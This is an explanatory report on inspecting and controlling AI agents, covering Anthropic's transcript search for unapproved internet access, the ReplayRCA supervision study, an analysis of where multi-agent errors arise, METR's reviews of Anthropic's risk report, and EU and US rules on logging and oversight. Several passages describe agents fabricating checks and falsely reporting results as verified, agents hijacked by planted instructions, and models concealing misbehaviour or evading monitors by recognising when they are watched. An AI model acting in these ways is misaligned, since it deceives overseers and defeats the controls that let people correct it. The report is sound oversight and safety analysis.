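Anthropic's search for these incidents shows how much inspection depends on which records people keep and examine. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it believed the models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That scan relied on an AI agent's search and missed a set of transcripts from tests in which models also had internet access. Anthropic noticed this set, which contained the fourth incident, only while gathering material for METR. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

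The first search missed the fourth incident because nobody had looked at the right transcripts, so a more perceptive reader would not have caught it. Anthropic could correct the mistake later because it had kept those transcripts. The wider search is much stronger evidence than the first, but about 98% of the transcripts went no further than its initial scan. An incident that left no sign of internet access in the text would not have reached the reviewer.

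The agent must also be unable to edit the records, as Rein argues. Even the best inspection therefore relies on a built-in mechanism, a log that the agent cannot change.

### ReplayRCA: explaining failures and preventing them

Inspection can take place after a run or during it, and a model that is good at one may not be good at the other. Canale and Soulis tested both in their simulated shop. The usual benchmarks for failure attribution compare a diagnosis with a human label, but ReplayRCA measures whether acting on the diagnosis makes the run succeed:

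1. A diagnosing model names one step of a failed run and one replacement action.
2. The software repeats the recorded actions up to that step and checks that every result matches the record exactly.
3. It carries out the replacement in place of the original action, and the same agent continues alone. It repeats this continuation five times.
4. As a placebo, it restores the same point and carries out the agent's original action, again with five continuations.

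The score is the difference, in percentage points:

score = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

An agent may succeed on a second try by luck, so the software used a placebo in which it restarted agents at random steps with their original actions. These agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. The software also discards or shortens free text in the replacement action so that the diagnosing model cannot pass the answer to the agent.

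In one 44-step run, the agent failed because its email to a customer was missing or incomplete. The models proposed different corrections, including these:

| Correction | Successes with it | Successes with the original action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the email at step 43 (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Look up a particular order at step 34 (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
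| Change a refund at step 42 (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The last correction made things worse, although it was only one step away from the best one.

In the after-the-fact track, 13 models diagnosed 62 failures. Each model saw the whole run and knew that the run had failed. Canale and Soulis chose failures that the agents tended to repeat, so that luck would play little part. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63), but none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from +45.2 to +28.1 when the researchers forced it to choose the last step, a shortcut that does very well on some label-based benchmarks.

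In the live track, five supervisors watched 87 recorded runs, comprising the same 62 failures and 25 successful runs. The software consulted the supervisor before each refund, cancellation, email, stock adjustment and final completion, about 17 times per run. Without knowing how the run would end, the supervisor could let the action proceed or replace it, but could intervene only once per run. The net score covers all 87 runs and subtracts five points for each intervention.

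| Supervisor | After the fact, 62 failures | Live, same 62 failures | Interventions in 25 good runs | Net live score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | 2 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not tested | +43.5 | 3 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | 1 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | 8 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | 3 | +18.1 |

Of the four models tested in both roles, only GPT-6.1 Sol did significantly worse when supervising live than when diagnosing failures afterward, by about 15 points (95% confidence interval 5 to 23). It intervened in all 62 failing runs, and it had the opportunity to do so in the right places, since 90% of its after-the-fact diagnoses named a step where a live supervisor could have acted.

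The difference seems to come from how and when GPT-6.1 Sol intervened. In 81% of its live interventions in failing runs, it made the agent read a document or an order instead of correcting the pending action, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. It also tended to act earlier. Making an agent read the refund policy leaves the later decision to the agent, which may get it wrong again. This is an example of the drawback of acting early, because GPT-6.1 Sol could find the mistake when it had the whole run and knew the outcome, but chose a less effective correction when it had to act before the run was finished and the outcome was known.

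The live results also weaken the objection that inspection comes too late. These supervisors read transcripts at a built-in approval point, and the best of them raised the success rate on failing runs by 45.5 percentage points. This combination requires someone to have already marked which actions are irreversible.

A retailer should expect a higher proportion of false alarms than in the test, where 71% of runs were heading for failure. If only 5% of real runs were heading for failure, a supervisor with Gemini 3.8 Flash's rates would intervene correctly in about 48 of every 1,000 runs and needlessly in 76. Needless interventions did almost no harm in the simulation, where the agent usually still completed the task, but they might do more harm in a real shop. The rate of needless interventions is also uncertain because it is based on two cases out of 25.

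The study is also limited because all 62 failures came from three small models in one simulated business, and one model produced 41 of them. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. At that setting, Claude Haiku 5.5's after-the-fact score rose from +32.3 to +47.4, so the ranking of the models means little. The main finding is that skill at explaining failures may not carry over to preventing them, so a company choosing a model for live supervision should test it on live supervision. Only one of the four models showed a significant gap, so the study does not show how common the problem is.

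ReplayRCA also covers only honest mistakes, so its results do not show how well these models would catch an agent that tried to deceive its supervisor. A successful repair also does not establish what caused the failure. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, correcting either step may produce the right refund. That is enough for an operator who wants the refund corrected, but a developer who wants to know why the agent skipped the policy needs other evidence.

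### Where errors enter and which controls reach them

The step that needs attention is often an early one. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, 88 of them from Who&When. For each run, they looked for the earliest fault whose consequences led to the failure. In the Who&When runs, this fault typically occurred 18% of the way through. The median distance from the fault to the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 42% of all the runs, an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information, and in 26% it made something up, such as a fact or a check it never performed.

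In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those runs. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One agent whose job was to verify results noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified.

Detection did not help much either. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Agents typically changed their next action but kept the false assumption behind it, so the problem came back in another form. For example, the returns agent might retry a failed payment without checking whether customer 204 was the right payee.

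Wang and colleagues then judged which controls could have both detected each fault and reached the affected part of the system. The table lists the main controls.

| Control | Runs it would have reached | Runs where it was the most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% | 11 |
| Goal, limits and permissions fixed at the start | 67% | 17 |
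| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% | 17 |
| Rule for ending a stalled run | 40% | 14 |
| Recording the source of each stored fact | 38% | 20 |
| Human review | 33% | 0 |
| Checkpoint | 1% | 0 |

The independent judge is a form of inspection, while most of the other controls are built in. Neither kind is clearly better. At the retailer, a check against the environment could have looked up who had bought the coat, and a record of sources could have shown that customer 204 came from a search that returned two results. Either might have stopped the payment without access to the model's internals.

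Checkpoints did badly because they do not detect errors by themselves. If someone had known where the error began, restoring the agents to just before that point would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agents would have followed the same faulty instructions.

These percentages are judgments about what a control would have reached. Unlike Canale and Soulis, Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents to test whether the control would have worked. Claude annotated the runs one at a time, and there is no measure of how far human annotators would agree. In the 88 Who&When runs, the starting point Claude marked was within one step of the human-labelled decisive step 59% of the time. It was earlier than the labelled step in 37 runs, often because a plan already contained the mistake that was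 carried out at that step. The runs came from question-answering and programming tasks in isolated environments. None changed an outside system, so the study offers no evidence on controls for payments or leaked data.

### The mechanisms against four kinds of trouble

Both studies mostly concern honest errors. The next table applies the main mechanisms to the retailer's case and adds hijacking, concealment and misuse.

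| Mechanism | Honest error | Hijacking by planted instructions | Concealment by the model | Misuse by the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the agent cannot edit | Shows the wrong payee | Shows the planted text, if it includes inputs | Can contradict a false report | Shows the request |
| Identity record | Identifies the instance and the employee | Names an employee who never wanted the action | Identifies the instance | Identifies the culprit |
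| Approval point | Helps if the prompt shows the mismatch | Helps if the approver notices the strange payee | Holds guarded actions whatever the motive | Useless if the culprit gives the approval |
| Stop or revocation | Prevents repeats | Prevents repeats | Works once someone discovers the problem | Works if someone else controls it |
| Undo | Recovers money, not disclosed data | May fail if the thief has moved the money | Works only on what someone discovers | May require recovery from the culprit's friend |
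| Probe on the model's internals | Finds no lie if the model believes its error | Can flag some planted instructions | Can distinguish some lies from errors | Can flag some harmful requests |
| Transcript review | Can find the error, but often names the wrong step | Can trace the planted text | Strong if the model admits its motive, weak if it does not | Weak if the request looks ordinary |
| Testing before release | Estimates the error rate on tested cases | Estimates resistance to known attacks | Weak if the model recognises the test | Cannot show which employees will cheat |

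Checking that the payee matches the buyer is a simple protection against honest errors. It also catches many hijacked refunds, because the attacker normally wants the money to go to someone else. It would not catch a hijacker who requests an improper refund to the correct customer.

Inspecting the model adds the most when detecting concealment, because reviewers cannot tell from a log alone whether a false statement was a lie or a mistake. The most important protection against misuse is a second person's approval, which has little to do with the model.

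The mechanisms also fail together more often than a reader would expect from their separate rows. For example, if the log omits the email, transcript reviewers may never see it, and nobody will add the case to next month's tests. A retailer with money for only one improvement should probably improve the log.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI developers face the same choice with more at stake, because their own agents can write code and influence research on future models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses whether misaligned models could cause catastrophic harm in such settings. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Much of the rest of the report depends on this claim, because if models cannot misbehave in secret, finding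 little serious misbehaviour is good evidence that little is occurring.

The report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. For most reversible threats from internal use, it argues that a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, that many of them would happen where monitors were watching, and that staff would catch at least one and respond. If monitors catch each attempt independently with probability d, the chance of catching at least one of n attempts is

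1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If d is only 10%, monitors have an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20 attempts. But if a single attempt can do irreversible harm, monitors have only a 10% chance of catching it, so a control that blocks the action matters far more. The calculation also doesn't hold if the model can tell when monitors are watching, because every attempt would then escape detection for the same reason. The report acknowledges that models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

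Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

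A model that lacks the skill to cause a catastrophe won't cause one even if its monitors are poor, so its good record is little evidence that the monitors work. When a more capable model replaces it, the developer loses the main reason to think the system is safe and may not know whether the other protections work.

The review was fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but METR states that Anthropic made no redactions and that no conclusions changed. The review is therefore better evidence of weaknesses in Anthropic's argument than of how well its monitors perform.

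In November, METR reviewed another part of the report, this time with access to extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research, so limited capabilities may not keep the risk low for long.

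## What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act requires logging, human oversight and monitoring only for systems it classes as high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The classification depends on what an agent is for, not how it works. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places customer-service agents that process refunds mainly under transparency and data protection rules, unless they feed into credit or insurance decisions. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk even if it runs on the same model.

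The retailer's returns agent could therefore email an order history to the wrong customer without breaching the Act's logging or oversight rules, though the leak might well breach data protection law. If the retailer also bought a hiring agent that reads applications, ranks candidates and emails rejections, the high-risk duties would cover that agent.

### The duties and their dates

The Act's "provider" is the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Here, the provider is the hiring agent's maker and the deployer is the retailer. The table summarises their main duties, using the current legal text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, *Article 14*, *Article 26* and *Article 72*, and the Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 19.

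| Article | Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime | Provider |
| 14 | Design it so that people can monitor it, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer |
| 19 and 26 | Keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months | Provider and deployer |
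| 26 | Assign competent, trained overseers with real authority; suspend use if the system appears to present a risk | Deployer |
| 72 | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale | Provider |

The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A July 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed most of them to 2 December 2027 and moved the start for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) notes that provisions without a date of their own still apply from August 2026. Article 72 appears to be one of these, but it obliges providers to check compliance with requirements that do not yet apply, so it will have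 little effect before the new dates.

Systems sold before the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could sell the retailer a hiring agent in November 2027 and remain exempt for years. The amendment does not specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change, though it should, because a new model can alter everything the agent does.

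### Unfinished technical standards

The articles are general, and technical standards are meant to supply the detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised, is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. European standards bodies are drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and a supporting standard on logging alone. Nannini and colleagues report that prEN 18229-1 was still a confidential working draft in early 2026, and that the standards bodies then aimed to finish by the end of the year. The logging standards that Zhao lists were still unfinished in September.

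Even finished standards may not help much with agents. Nannini and colleagues find that the planned set does not cover delegation between agents, memory that builds up across sessions and changes an agent's behaviour, or tools that an agent discovers while running. A provider could follow every standard and still have no legal presumption of compliance for the riskiest parts of its product. ISO/IEC 42105, an international guide to human oversight, is written for systems that present separate outputs to a human reviewer, so it fits teams of agents poorly. Following it also creates no presumption of compliance, because it is only guidance.

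### What the logs must contain

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that help to identify risks, support monitoring after sale and let the deployer follow the system's operation. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when the system was in use, which database it searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. The maker of a hiring agent must decide for itself whether to record the arguments of each tool call, the agent instance that made it or the person who approved it. Article 12 does not mention protecting logs against tampering.

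*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for compliance, because many serious failures arise from poor delegation or oversight. Nannini and colleagues also want a record of each approval request, the decision and the reason for it. This would be useful, since 500 approvals two seconds apart would show that nobody was reading what they approved. It is less certain that the law requires it, because lawmakers explicitly required the names of human verifiers only for biometric identification.

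Six months may also be too short, because a pattern of biased rejections can take years to emerge. The retention period must suit the system's purpose, so a hiring agent arguably needs a longer one, although data protection law may limit its length.

The duty also covers only logs under the company's own control. If the hiring agent asks another company's agent to check references, the provider and the retailer may both lack the record of that check. The July amendment offers a partial remedy. The provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models and tools must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, and breaches can lead to fines. The provider could use that agreement to obtain the other agent's logs. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

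### Speed and irreversible actions

Article 14 lets overseers "reverse" an output, but the hiring agent might send 300 rejections before anyone reads the first one. The retailer can apologise and reopen an application, but the candidate may have taken another job by then. Nannini and colleagues argue that reviewing such actions afterwards is not enough if being unable to undo them leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider then needs controls that work in time, such as confirmation prompts, undo functions where possible and limits on autonomy that the deployer can adjust. The measures depend on the provider's risk assessment, so there is no general duty to seek approval before every irreversible action.

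They also argue that these controls must be outside the model, because training may have taught it to evade oversight even when its instructions forbid it to.

The stop button must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", which can conflict with stopping quickly. If the agent has marked ten candidates as rejected but emailed only four, an immediate stop leaves the other six unaware that they were rejected. The provider has to work out in advance where each task can safely stop, and whether the software should finish or reverse a half-completed step.

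Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people. Their criticism applies most clearly to oversight that relies on a person following every step. Article 14 is more flexible, since it requires measures in proportion to the system's risks and autonomy. But it also requires oversight to be effective, and people often approve actions they should refuse. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures she could not realistically have prevented.

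### Holding only the steps that depend on an approval

If every approval stops the whole run, companies have a reason to ask for fewer approvals. Nannini and colleagues propose that the software should track which planned steps need the result of a held action, hold only those, and let the rest continue. Once a person has decided, the software checks the waiting steps against current information before running them. A return at the retailer might work like this:

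| Step | Uses the result of | While the refund awaits approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the customer | None | Already done |
| 2. Refund 134 euros | Step 1 | Waits for approval |
| 3. Add the coat to the stock count | None | Goes ahead |
| 4. Email the payment reference to the customer | Steps 1 and 2 | Waits for step 2 |
| 5. Put the coat back on sale | Step 3 | Goes ahead |

The method saves time, but a step can be unsafe to run even if it does not use the held action's result. If the employee refuses the refund because the return came too late, the retailer may have to send back a coat it has just sold to someone else.

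In the retailer's original mistake, the software would have held the refund but sent the email with customer 118's order history, because the email relied on the result of the customer search, not of the refund. This gap is more serious because the retailer could charge back the refund but could not recall the email. To prevent this, the retailer would need to give the email its own approval point or hold every step that relies on the same doubtful fact, here the customer's identity. The software also needs a list of the planned steps in advance, which is difficult to provide when an agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last.

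### Sub-agents and unclear responsibility

An agent that delegates to three specialist sub-agents could legally count as one AI system or four. According to Nannini and colleagues, this depends on whether the sub-agents are sold separately or are only internal parts. The classification determines whether the product needs one compliance assessment or several.

A deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If the retailer bought a general office agent and began using it to rank job applicants, it would have to meet the requirements on logging and oversight design itself. The July amendment requires the original provider to share documentation, known failures and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A retailer that overlooked that condition could take on the duties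 without the information it needs to fulfil them.

Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem and argue that duties to disclose information do not adequately solve it. Their criticism is convincing where the retailer needs to know which company's agent made a mistake, because documentation written before the sale cannot show that. Recording the agent's identity with each action could show it, but Articles 12 and 14 do not require such a record for each agent.

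Article 72 requires monitoring to cover, where relevant, a system's interactions with other AI systems. This matters for agents, which can pick up new behaviour from one another or from their own stored memory. Nannini and colleagues suggest saving dated versions of an agent's tools, memory and rules, and comparing its behaviour with what the provider originally assessed. They conclude that a high-risk agent does not meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes in ways the provider cannot trace. If regulators adopt this strict reading, many agents with long-term memory may be hard to sell for high-risk uses after December 2027.

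### US state laws

Three US states regulate the developers of the most capable models instead of particular uses of AI. *New York RAISE Act* by The Paypers (2026) compares the state laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the Illinois audits.

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
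| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

New York's duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The retailer would have no duties under these laws, though the developer of the model it rents might.

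None of these duties specifies what an agent's log must contain, how an agent must identify itself or whether a company must be able to reverse the agent's actions. A developer may cover these in its safety framework, but it decides how much to promise. Reporting deadlines also depend on the developer noticing the incident, which took Anthropic seven months in one case. The Illinois audits could add the most if auditors test whether monitoring and stop controls work, since a published framework only describes them.

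### Relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable

A company could require approval for most of a new agent's actions, then for fewer as the agent proves reliable. This fits the requirement for proportionate measures in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, and it lets reviewers concentrate on agents that have not yet proved reliable.

The main objection is that a good record on easy tasks may not carry over to hard ones. The returns agent might handle 1,000 returns without a mistake, but if only ten involved two customers with the same surname, its record shows little about such cases. A record of correct refunds is also weak evidence about how it handles emails, and a record from one model version may not hold for the next.

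When the retailer relaxes approval, fewer people check the agent's work, so it also gets less of the evidence that justified relaxing approval. The retailer should relax approval separately for each kind of action, keep checking a random sample, and restore the requirement after a serious mistake or a change of model. It should keep requiring approval for disclosures that nobody can undo, however good the agent's record is.

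### Prescribing mechanisms or measuring performance

A law can require a specific mechanism, such as keeping logs for six months, or a result, such as effective oversight. The EU AI Act does both, but Article 14, which requires oversight to be effective, does not define how to measure effectiveness.

When rules prescribe specific mechanisms, an inspector can check for a log or a stop button before anyone is harmed, and a small company knows what it has to buy. Prescription is most valuable for records, because nobody can recreate a missing log entry after an incident. It is also useful because measuring harm directly is often impractical, since confirming that a failure is very rare can take millions of runs.

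The best argument for performance rules is that a mechanism can be present and still fail. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated reviewer blocked far more dangerous commands than people did, so a law that required human approval of every command and treated it as sufficient would have favoured the weaker control. A performance rule could require that reviewers catch at least 80% of planted errors, that a stop command reaches queued jobs within a minute, or that staff can restore yesterday's data within two hours.

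Some of these tests are cheap. If reviewers' true detection rate were below 80%, they would have less than a 5% chance of catching 14 planted errors out of 14:

0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044

The company being tested could choose obvious errors, so a regulator or independent auditor should choose them.

Regulators could reasonably prescribe logs and identity records, because these must exist before anything goes wrong. The logs would need fields relevant to the potential harm, such as the recipient of each email. Regulators could also reasonably require measured results from approval points, stop controls and backups.
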